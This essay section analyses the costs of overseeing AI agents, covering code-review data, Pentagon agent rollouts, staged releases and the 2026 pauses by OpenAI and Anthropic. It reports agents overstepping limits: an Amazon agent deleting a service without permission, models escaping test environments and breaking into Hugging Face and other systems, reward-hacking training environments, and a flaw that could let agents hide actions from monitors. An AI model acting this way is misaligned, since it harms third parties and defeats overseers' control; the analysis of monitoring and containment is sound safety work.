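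Recovery matters most once an agent acts on its own. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that Kiro, an agent at Amazon's cloud business, deleted a software service to rebuild it without needing anyone's permission, causing a 13-hour outage. Testing on an isolated copy might have exposed the problem, and stricter access rights could have prevented the deletion.

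### When human approval is worth its cost

Suppose a share e of the agent's orders are wrong, each wrong order costs L, the clerk catches a share k of them, and each check costs c. Checking every order pays if

ekL > c

If 1% of orders are wrong, each wrong order costs $300, and the clerk catches 80% of them, each check saves $2.40 on average. If a check takes $2 of the clerk's time, it saves slightly more than it costs. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, a check saves only $1.20, and the company should let the agent send ordinary orders without approval. The clerk should still check orders where a mistake could cost far more than $300.

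The clerk may also start approving some orders without reading them. If he catches only 20% of the errors, each check saves 60 cents, although the log still shows that a person approved every order. A company therefore needs to measure the share of errors he catches, for example by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the queue.

The US Army's cyber command is making this kind of decision task by task. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), it began using agents for a handful of roles in April 2026 and has since planned agents for every role in a cyber protection team. Its commander said in October that staff were deciding daily and weekly which tasks agents could do alone, but that for now a person remained involved in all the agents' work. The range of work has therefore grown faster than the agents' autonomy, which increases the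 need for human checking. The commander gave no error rates or hours of review, so outsiders cannot judge whether that balance is right.

### What happened to code review when output doubled

The best measurements of this support work come from software. Developers propose a change to a program in a "pull request", which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

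| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. An estimated nine times as many pull requests now went without human review as before.

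AI may not have caused the whole doubling, because developers chose when to start using the tools and other things changed at the company over the same period. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI use multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5. Two stricter methods gave an average gain closer to 15%, with weak statistical support, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

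Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are weak tests, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because they miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality because approval had become easier to get.

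The company is also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. In code repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was 12% and not statistically significant.

### An estimate of review demand

Suppose a team produces 100 pull requests a week, a person reviews 89 of them, and each review takes 30 minutes. From these assumed figures, the table estimates the weekly hours of human review if output doubles. The last two rows also assume that review time rises in proportion to the size of the change, the median of which grew from 35 to 61 lines at He and colleagues' company.

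| Situation | Share reviewed by a person | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 89% | 45 |
| Output doubles | 89% | 89 |
| Output doubles, fewer reviews | 68% | 68 |
| Output doubles, larger changes | 89% | 155 |
| Output doubles, larger changes, fewer reviews | 68% | 119 |

If the team keeps its old standard, review demand at least doubles and could rise about three and a half times. Even if it lets review coverage fall to 68%, it needs 50% more hours than before.

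Review time reduces the gain from faster writing. Suppose each pull request originally took five hours to write, and the team spent about 545 hours a week on writing and review. If a tool halves the writing time and the same people still review to the old standard, they can produce about 185 pull requests a week rather than 200. With larger changes, they can produce about 166.

Automated review can do some of this work, and it costs much less than a colleague's time. It is still unclear whether it catches the same faults. It also doesn't teach colleagues how the new code works, which is one purpose of human review.

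Public code shows the same pressure, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, it fell below 30%. But colleagues had reviewed only about half of these contributors' pull requests in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so some of the gap reflects how they already worked. The typical gap between AI and non-AI code also disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.

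AI-written code may also need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. If each round took the same time, that would raise the 89 hours in the table to about 100. He et al. found no increase in rounds at their company, although AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. More rounds and less review can both occur if reviewers examine a few changes closely and let the rest through.

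### More code than releases

A merged change isn't yet a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. For developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, they estimated these increases:

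| Output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

By these figures, each release now contains more than twice as many commits. The data cannot show whether releases have become larger or better. Demirer and colleagues think the main reason is that people still do the later work, such as reviewing changes and launching the software.

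They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the simplest version of such a model, where the two have equal weight and both start at 1, AI output X and human effort H produce

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If H stays the same, doubling X raises Y by about 21%, and even unlimited X raises Y by only 26%. After the first doubling, almost all further gains must come from more human capacity or from tools that take over the human work. This explains why adopters might keep adding support even when the agents are cheap.

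Demirer and colleagues also looked for benefits to users. The number of new apps grew in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not grow in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, so they provide little evidence about the value of the extra code at He and colleagues' company.

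### The Pentagon's hundred thousand agents

GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's platform for commercial AI tools, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, according to Google's announcement (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). In March 2026 the department added Agent Designer, which lets staff build agents by describing what they want. The department offered the tool to all 3 million personnel and said they could share their agents with their teams "for immediate deployment" (Department of War, *Launch of Agent Designer*).

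In less than five weeks they built over 103,000 agents and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense. A session is one use of one agent by one person. The average was about 11 sessions per agent, but popular agents can have thousands, so most of the others must have had very few. The official put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week, below the weekly average of at least 220,000 implied by the totals. Some early users may have been trying the tool out.

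Many of these agents are still used only for drafting. They prepare reports on lessons learned or estimates of what an operation would need, and a person is supposed to check the result. The platform's security authorisation covers only unclassified work.

*The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the number of people using commercial AI tools at the department rose from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million in June. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure in September. These figures measure use, not benefit. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that AI could cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five, which would save 145 hours even if careful checking took another 50. An army captain told a conference in November that an agent had cut one cyber task from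 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. Both men promote the tools, and neither claim includes a measure of quality.

Oversight has grown more slowly than use. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) describes a GAO report from October. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. A council meant to share good practice did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

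The staff count and the council's lapse predate Agent Designer, so the new agents did not cause them. The department also has a separate team that tests AI systems. But it offered agents to 3 million people while one of its main sources of support was short of staff. In Eccles's account of the Pacific war, shortages like this preceded lavish and wasteful corrections. No figures so far show such a correction at the department.

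The department may also find it hard to tell what the agents cost. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon. Some officials told GAO that AI-related costs were hard to understand, according to the GAO summary reprinted in beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*. GAO recommended that all four agencies systematically collect lessons from these purchases.

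### Escalation or ordinary adoption

The report's first question is whether the new commitments arose from the earlier ones. At the company in He and colleagues' paper, automated review clearly expanded to handle the extra code, but the number of human reviewers probably grew because the company had more developers. Total output grew by a factor of 3.1 and output per developer by 2.1, so the number of active developers must have grown by a factor of about 1.5, the same as the number of reviewers. The company seems to have relied on automated review for the extra output per developer.

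The news that followed was mixed. The company learned that reviews were slower and less thorough, but it did not learn that its software was worse. The GAO report describes problems with the Pentagon's oversight but contains little information about whether the Pentagon's agents are useful.

On present evidence, the software company would probably not have done better by stopping. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool by the end, rose from $42 to $856. Assuming a developer costs the company $12,000 a month, the tool pays for itself if it makes the developer's work worth about 7% more, plus enough to cover any extra review. That gain should be easy to reach if even a modest part of the added code is useful. If spending rose another twentyfold, to about $17,000, the tool would cost more than the developer.

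Tool spending per pull request rose roughly twelvefold, from about $1.60 to $19, whereas falling unit costs would have been a sign of ordinary adoption. These figures overstate the increase because they leave out the cost of Cursor, the tool the company was replacing, so some of the growth was a switch between suppliers. Each request may also have become more valuable, since developers were making larger changes. Still, a company in this position should set a spending level at which somebody has to show what the extra code earns.

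Agents can share some of the support they need. The Pentagon's agents run on one platform under one security authorisation, so an additional agent doesn't need a new login system. The support needed per agent therefore falls as the number of agents grows. The human checking needed per agent doesn't fall in this way, because someone has to read each report separately.

Adopters can also cancel individual tools fairly easily. The software company dropped Cursor in February 2026, a year after its first recorded use of the tool. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT in August after months of security testing. Having two suppliers makes it easier to leave either, though adding a new one can take months.

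Going back to human work is harder, because the people may have left. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, returned some customer service to human staff after relying heavily on an AI assistant. This partial reversal is evidence against escalation, since the company changed course instead of defending its first choice. The first choice was not necessarily a mistake, because a company may have to try the assistant on all its customers to learn which ones need a person. The quarry could keep a return to human work practical by having its clerk place a few orders himself each week.

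The Pentagon has less room to reverse. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports a GAO finding that the department shed about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effects. At an event covered by DefenseScoop (2026), a Pentagon official said the department had lost "some really, really good people" and presented GenAI.mil as part of the answer. The cuts came before the agents, but if the remaining staff now depend on agents to get through their work, leaving the platform gets harder every month, even if the department spends nothing more on it.

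None of this evidence establishes escalation in the strict sense. A test at the Pentagon would need to compare the hours its agents save, minus the time spent checking and correcting their work, with their full cost. It would then need to determine whether the department kept expanding the agents that lost money. The Pentagon has over 100,000 agents, but a sample of a few hundred would be enough to start.

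## Developers that release AI agents in stages

Companies that make AI agents also release them in stages. A developer trains a model, tests it, lets its own staff use it, offers it to a few outsiders and then sells it widely. In principle, each stage produces evidence about whether the next one is safe.

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs. In February it published a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. In November it published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

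OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 while researchers worked with smaller versions. In August of that year, two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model, so OpenAI couldn't control when the public would get something similar. It also couldn't withdraw GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their most capable models on computers they control and sell access to them, so they can withdraw a model that causes problems.

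### What a limited release can reveal

Suppose testers give an agent n tasks and none of them causes a serious incident. If incidents really occur at a rate of r per task, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − r)ⁿ

which is about 5% when r is 3/n. After 100,000 tasks without an incident, a developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. But if a general release then brings 100 million tasks a week, the test results would still be consistent with 3,000 incidents a week.

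If a test has no incidents and the next stage has m times as many tasks, the test rules out an average of more than about 3m incidents in that stage. This limit is 30 for a tenfold increase and 3,000 for a thousandfold one, so expanding gradually is safer than going from a small trial straight to everyone.

Testing an AI agent with a small group first is a reliable guide to wider release only if later users behave like the testers. Invited testers seldom include criminals. Similarly, a single conveyor may not attract thieves who would target a group of ten.

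Developers now release a model's abilities in stages too. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its new flagship, Astra, as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company planned to offer Astra widely but to give its most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more people who defend computer systems.

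OpenAI's own test results supported releasing Astra. In simulations designed to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. By the formula above, even 100 runs without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of harmful cyber requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for the older model. It failed to refuse about one in twelve, so OpenAI also needs monitoring and limits on access.

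Limited access makes such results harder for anyone else to check. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made this criticism of Anthropic in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, noting that the company had withheld a model without giving false-alarm rates or comparing it with existing security tools. Most of the evidence from a limited stage goes to the developer, which also stands to gain from moving to the next stage.

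### Incidents before release

The best-known incidents of 2026 happened before developers had decided to release the models involved. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models also broke into four other services.

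On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with a Claude model, this time during a test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

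All these models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the models were more dangerous during testing than they would have been on sale, and a rule that covered only release could not have helped. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson making a similar point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

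OpenAI also had warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's investigation, dates the behaviour behind the breach to May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping from their test environments. Whether continuing the tests was escalation in the strict sense depends on who had seen those signs and how they interpreted them. If the company's leaders had not seen them, continuing was a failure of management but not a decision to ignore the warnings.

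### What the developers added

The table lists the main protections in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detectors that check a model's internal activity, then automated investigators; a target of 30 minutes for alerts | A detector that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person |
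| Containment | Stronger isolation, with several barriers between risky work and the internet | Stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests |
| Staff | A central process for responding to incidents | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy |
| Outsiders | Reviews of the July incident | A planned review; new rules for outside evaluators |

Anthropic began moving the engineers in April, before the July incidents, because it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and its staff were using far more agents. The move was a supporting commitment for models Anthropic already had, but Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outsiders.

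Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria are a good way to keep a temporary effort from becoming permanent, but monitoring has to continue for as long as the agents run.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. If the monitoring systems needed monitoring at the same rate, s would be 0.2 and the support multiplier 1.25. That multiplier is much lower than any of the armies', but it leaves out staff, isolation and delay.

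Human review is harder to scale up. When OpenAI's system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the work. Such alerts are presumably rare. But suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a day, one task in a thousand sets off a false alarm, and each alarm takes ten minutes to check. Checking them would take about 167 hours a day, which would require 21 full-time staff. Ten times as many tasks would require about 210, unless the detector improved.

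Anthropic has already had this kind of trouble with its "training environments", where its models practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing these environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10% for repair. Even after that, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

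To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to escape and attack other systems. It had misbehaved less before this training. A normal training run would contain a much smaller share of faulty environments, so the experiment doesn't show how much such environments contributed to the real incidents. It does suggest that too little checking can increase the need for containment.

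Testing the safeguards around AI agents can require further safeguards. In the autumn, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet before engineers repaired the flaws. Anthropic advises outside evaluators to run tests of this kind inside a second isolated environment.

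### What outside reviewers could see

OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was working with CrowdStrike, a security company, and with METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour by AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7–13 July. That period includes many of the events that led to the breach, but not the weeks after May when OpenAI missed its warnings. Reviewers who see only that week can't say much about whether managers should have stopped sooner.

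In October, METR and Redwood published the results of another review, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

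METR and Redwood could report what they found, but OpenAI decided how to respond. These reviewers therefore had less power than the newcomers in Boulding and colleagues' experiments, who took over deciding whether to stop.

### Computing and long contracts

A developer also needs chips, buildings and electricity. Some of these run agents already on sale, so they are a supporting commitment like the quarry's power line. The rest train the next model, which is more like buying a second crusher. The same chips can often do both jobs, so a developer's total investment doesn't show how much was needed because of earlier releases.

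Totals also mix plans with spending. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or an average of $175 billion a year, when its annual revenue was running at around $20 billion. OpenAI had not yet spent most of the $1.4 trillion, and only the unspent money that it can't avoid paying is an exit cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is a price for the whole company, not money it has received.

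Suppose a developer signs a five-year contract for $10 billion of computing a year. If it keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after its other costs, it needs about $16.7 billion of sales a year to pay for the contract. If it leaves after one year, it still owes $40 billion. Renting the capacity to others at 70% of the contract price would recover $28 billion, so leaving would cost $12 billion. If it could get only 20% of the price, leaving would cost $32 billion.

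The resale price of the chips depends on why the developer is giving them up. Rivals may be glad to take them if the problem is with that developer's own models, but few will want them if the whole industry has to slow down. Long contracts therefore make stopping most expensive when every developer needs to stop, although none would fall behind its rivals if they all paused together.

A pause in training costs much less than leaving. At $10 billion a year, 11 days of computing costs about $300 million, and the developer loses less than that if it uses the chips to serve customers or do safety research during the pause. Halting sales would be a much harder decision, because sales pay for the contract.

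Anthropic now has public shareholders as well, having listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev. Shareholders might press a company to resume too early after a pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day a training delay made headlines, but the post points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

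### The pauses of 2026

| Developer | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Cyber tests of unreleased models by outsiders and higher-risk training | The tests and most of the training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
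| OpenAI, 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, for at least six weeks | Planned to start in January |

These pauses are evidence against escalation in the strict sense, because both companies stopped work they wanted to do. OpenAI said the August changes had delayed its research at great cost. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. In terms of the conveyor example, q was not zero, because OpenAI used its right to stop.

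But the company shelved one version of the model without changing course, and a better version went on sale seven weeks later. Bloomberg describes OpenAI as in a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers. None of the announced pauses withdrew a product that customers were already using, so we can't tell from them whether either company would give up a model that was earning a lot of money.

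The first pause did not solve the problem. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter rules, another model in training gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI paused again for 11 days. Restarting then could be reasonable if the repairs were good. OpenAI had tested them and cut its training environments off from the live internet, but it said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a modest standard. Training had been running again for three weeks when METR and Redwood reported the other weaknesses.

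Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the purpose of the company's November delay was to improve alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its makers intend, and security for its model weights, which a thief could copy. He said the delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up half its lead.

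techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the work is good enough to start. The company also released new versions of two models on 9 November. The objection about checking is sound, though the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements there would carry legal risk. The delay probably happened, but outsiders can't tell whether it was as long as Anthropic says, or what would have made it longer.

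Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If a company trained such a model every three months, 14 days would be about 15% of the interval. Research would be delayed by less than that, since researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would be two-thirds to nearly all of the interval.

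### Rules that developers can change

A developer's stop rule is weaker if the developer can rewrite it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. securitycareershelp.pages.dev's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relays reporting by TIME magazine, says the company now commits to delaying only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company also promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

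Anthropic argued that it couldn't make such commitments alone. That is a fair objection to a rule that would let a less careful rival take the lead. But under the new wording, a company in second place never has to delay, however dangerous its models are. If every developer adopted the same rule, they could all continue without delay as long as each thought another was ahead.

Dropping the promise made escalation easier, but it is not proof that escalation occurred. Anthropic has paused work several times since. In Boulding and colleagues' experiments, rules that executives wrote for themselves made little difference, so the old promise may have been less effective than it seemed.

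OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. When Astra reached the Critical level, the framework required stronger safeguards during development and before release. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating. It then added protections and on 1 September judged them sufficient for release. The threshold therefore mainly triggered supporting commitments. It could still stop a model if its safeguards fell short, but OpenAI itself decides whether they do.

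Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had good reasons to, since the July incident happened during testing and the company wanted rules that covered more of a model's development. McGrath and colleagues' case for revising criteria as a firm learns applies here, but so does Adner and Levinthal's worry, because a company that changes its limits as it approaches them may never reach one. OpenAI could address that worry by publishing each old threshold beside its replacement and saying whether Astra would have passed both.

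Stopping a model has become technically easier, though someone still has to order it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's new Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### The developers' reasons and their critics

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on choices such as whether a developer holds back a model when something looks wrong.

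Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races in order to set a good example, it encourages others to race too.

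The disagreement is partly about what rivals would do. Suppose a developer estimates a chance a of causing a disaster if it carries on. A pause would cut this to b, but with probability t a rival would take the lead, and then the chance of disaster would be r. Looking only at safety, the pause is worthwhile if

a > (1 − t)b + tr

If a is 4%, b is 2% and r is 6%, the developer should pause when the chance of losing the lead is below 50%. If the rival is no more dangerous than the developer, the developer should pause however likely it is to lose the lead. A developer can therefore justify carrying on only if it believes the rival is more dangerous. If two developers each believe this about the other, at least one of them is wrong.

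The same formula makes short pauses look attractive to a leading company, since six weeks may only slightly reduce its chance of staying ahead. One company would find it much harder to justify the years-long pause that Lifland wants, so he asks for an international agreement. Both companies have also called for shared limits. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, though such proposals do little to constrain the companies making them until somebody adopts them.

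Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the pauses go far enough. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. Others feared that executives would choose profits over safety. People who talk to reporters anonymously may be more worried than their colleagues, so these interviews don't show how common such views are. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that neither company had announced a general halt.

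The added monitoring and containment are escalation in the broad sense, because earlier models created the need for them. Developers have also had bad news more than once. Whether this is escalation in the strict sense depends on whether stopping would have been better, which depends partly on whose losses are counted. A developer weighs its own revenue and reputation against delay. Hugging Face and the other organisations that OpenAI's agents reached also bore some of the risk, and they had no say in the tests. Counting their losses makes it harder to defend running the July tests without stronger isolation. It doesn't settle whether a developer should have stopped training altogether, because that depends on much larger benefits and dangers that nobody has measured.

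### Compared with the Marines in Beirut

American Marines went to Beirut in 1982 as a supposedly neutral force, and about a year later American warships were firing at targets that threatened the Lebanese army. The AI developers' protective measures have grown quickly but have so far stayed closer to their original purpose. Most are barriers, monitoring and repairs to the developers' own systems.

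Releasing an AI agent is also easier to reverse than deploying troops. A developer can halt a model in seconds, while withdrawing troops takes weeks and may abandon allies who relied on them. But the developer can't withdraw a stolen copy or the knowledge that such a model is possible. As with other technologies, customers and long contracts make stopping more expensive over time.

The attackers differ more, because the intruders in July were the models themselves, while the threat to the Marines came from outside their own force. Outsiders may also want to steal or misuse a model, and better models can help them. In the crusher example, suppose new tools make each dollar that thieves spend three times as effective. The company's best spending on protection rises from $22,500 to $30,000, but its chance of keeping the crusher still falls from 75% to 50%. If its guards' tools improve equally,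 both figures stay where they were. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so security will depend heavily on whether defence improves as fast as attack.

Reagan could end the American part in the Beirut force by his own decision. Altman and Amodei can each stop only their own company, and a government that could stop both companies would still have to reach an agreement with China.
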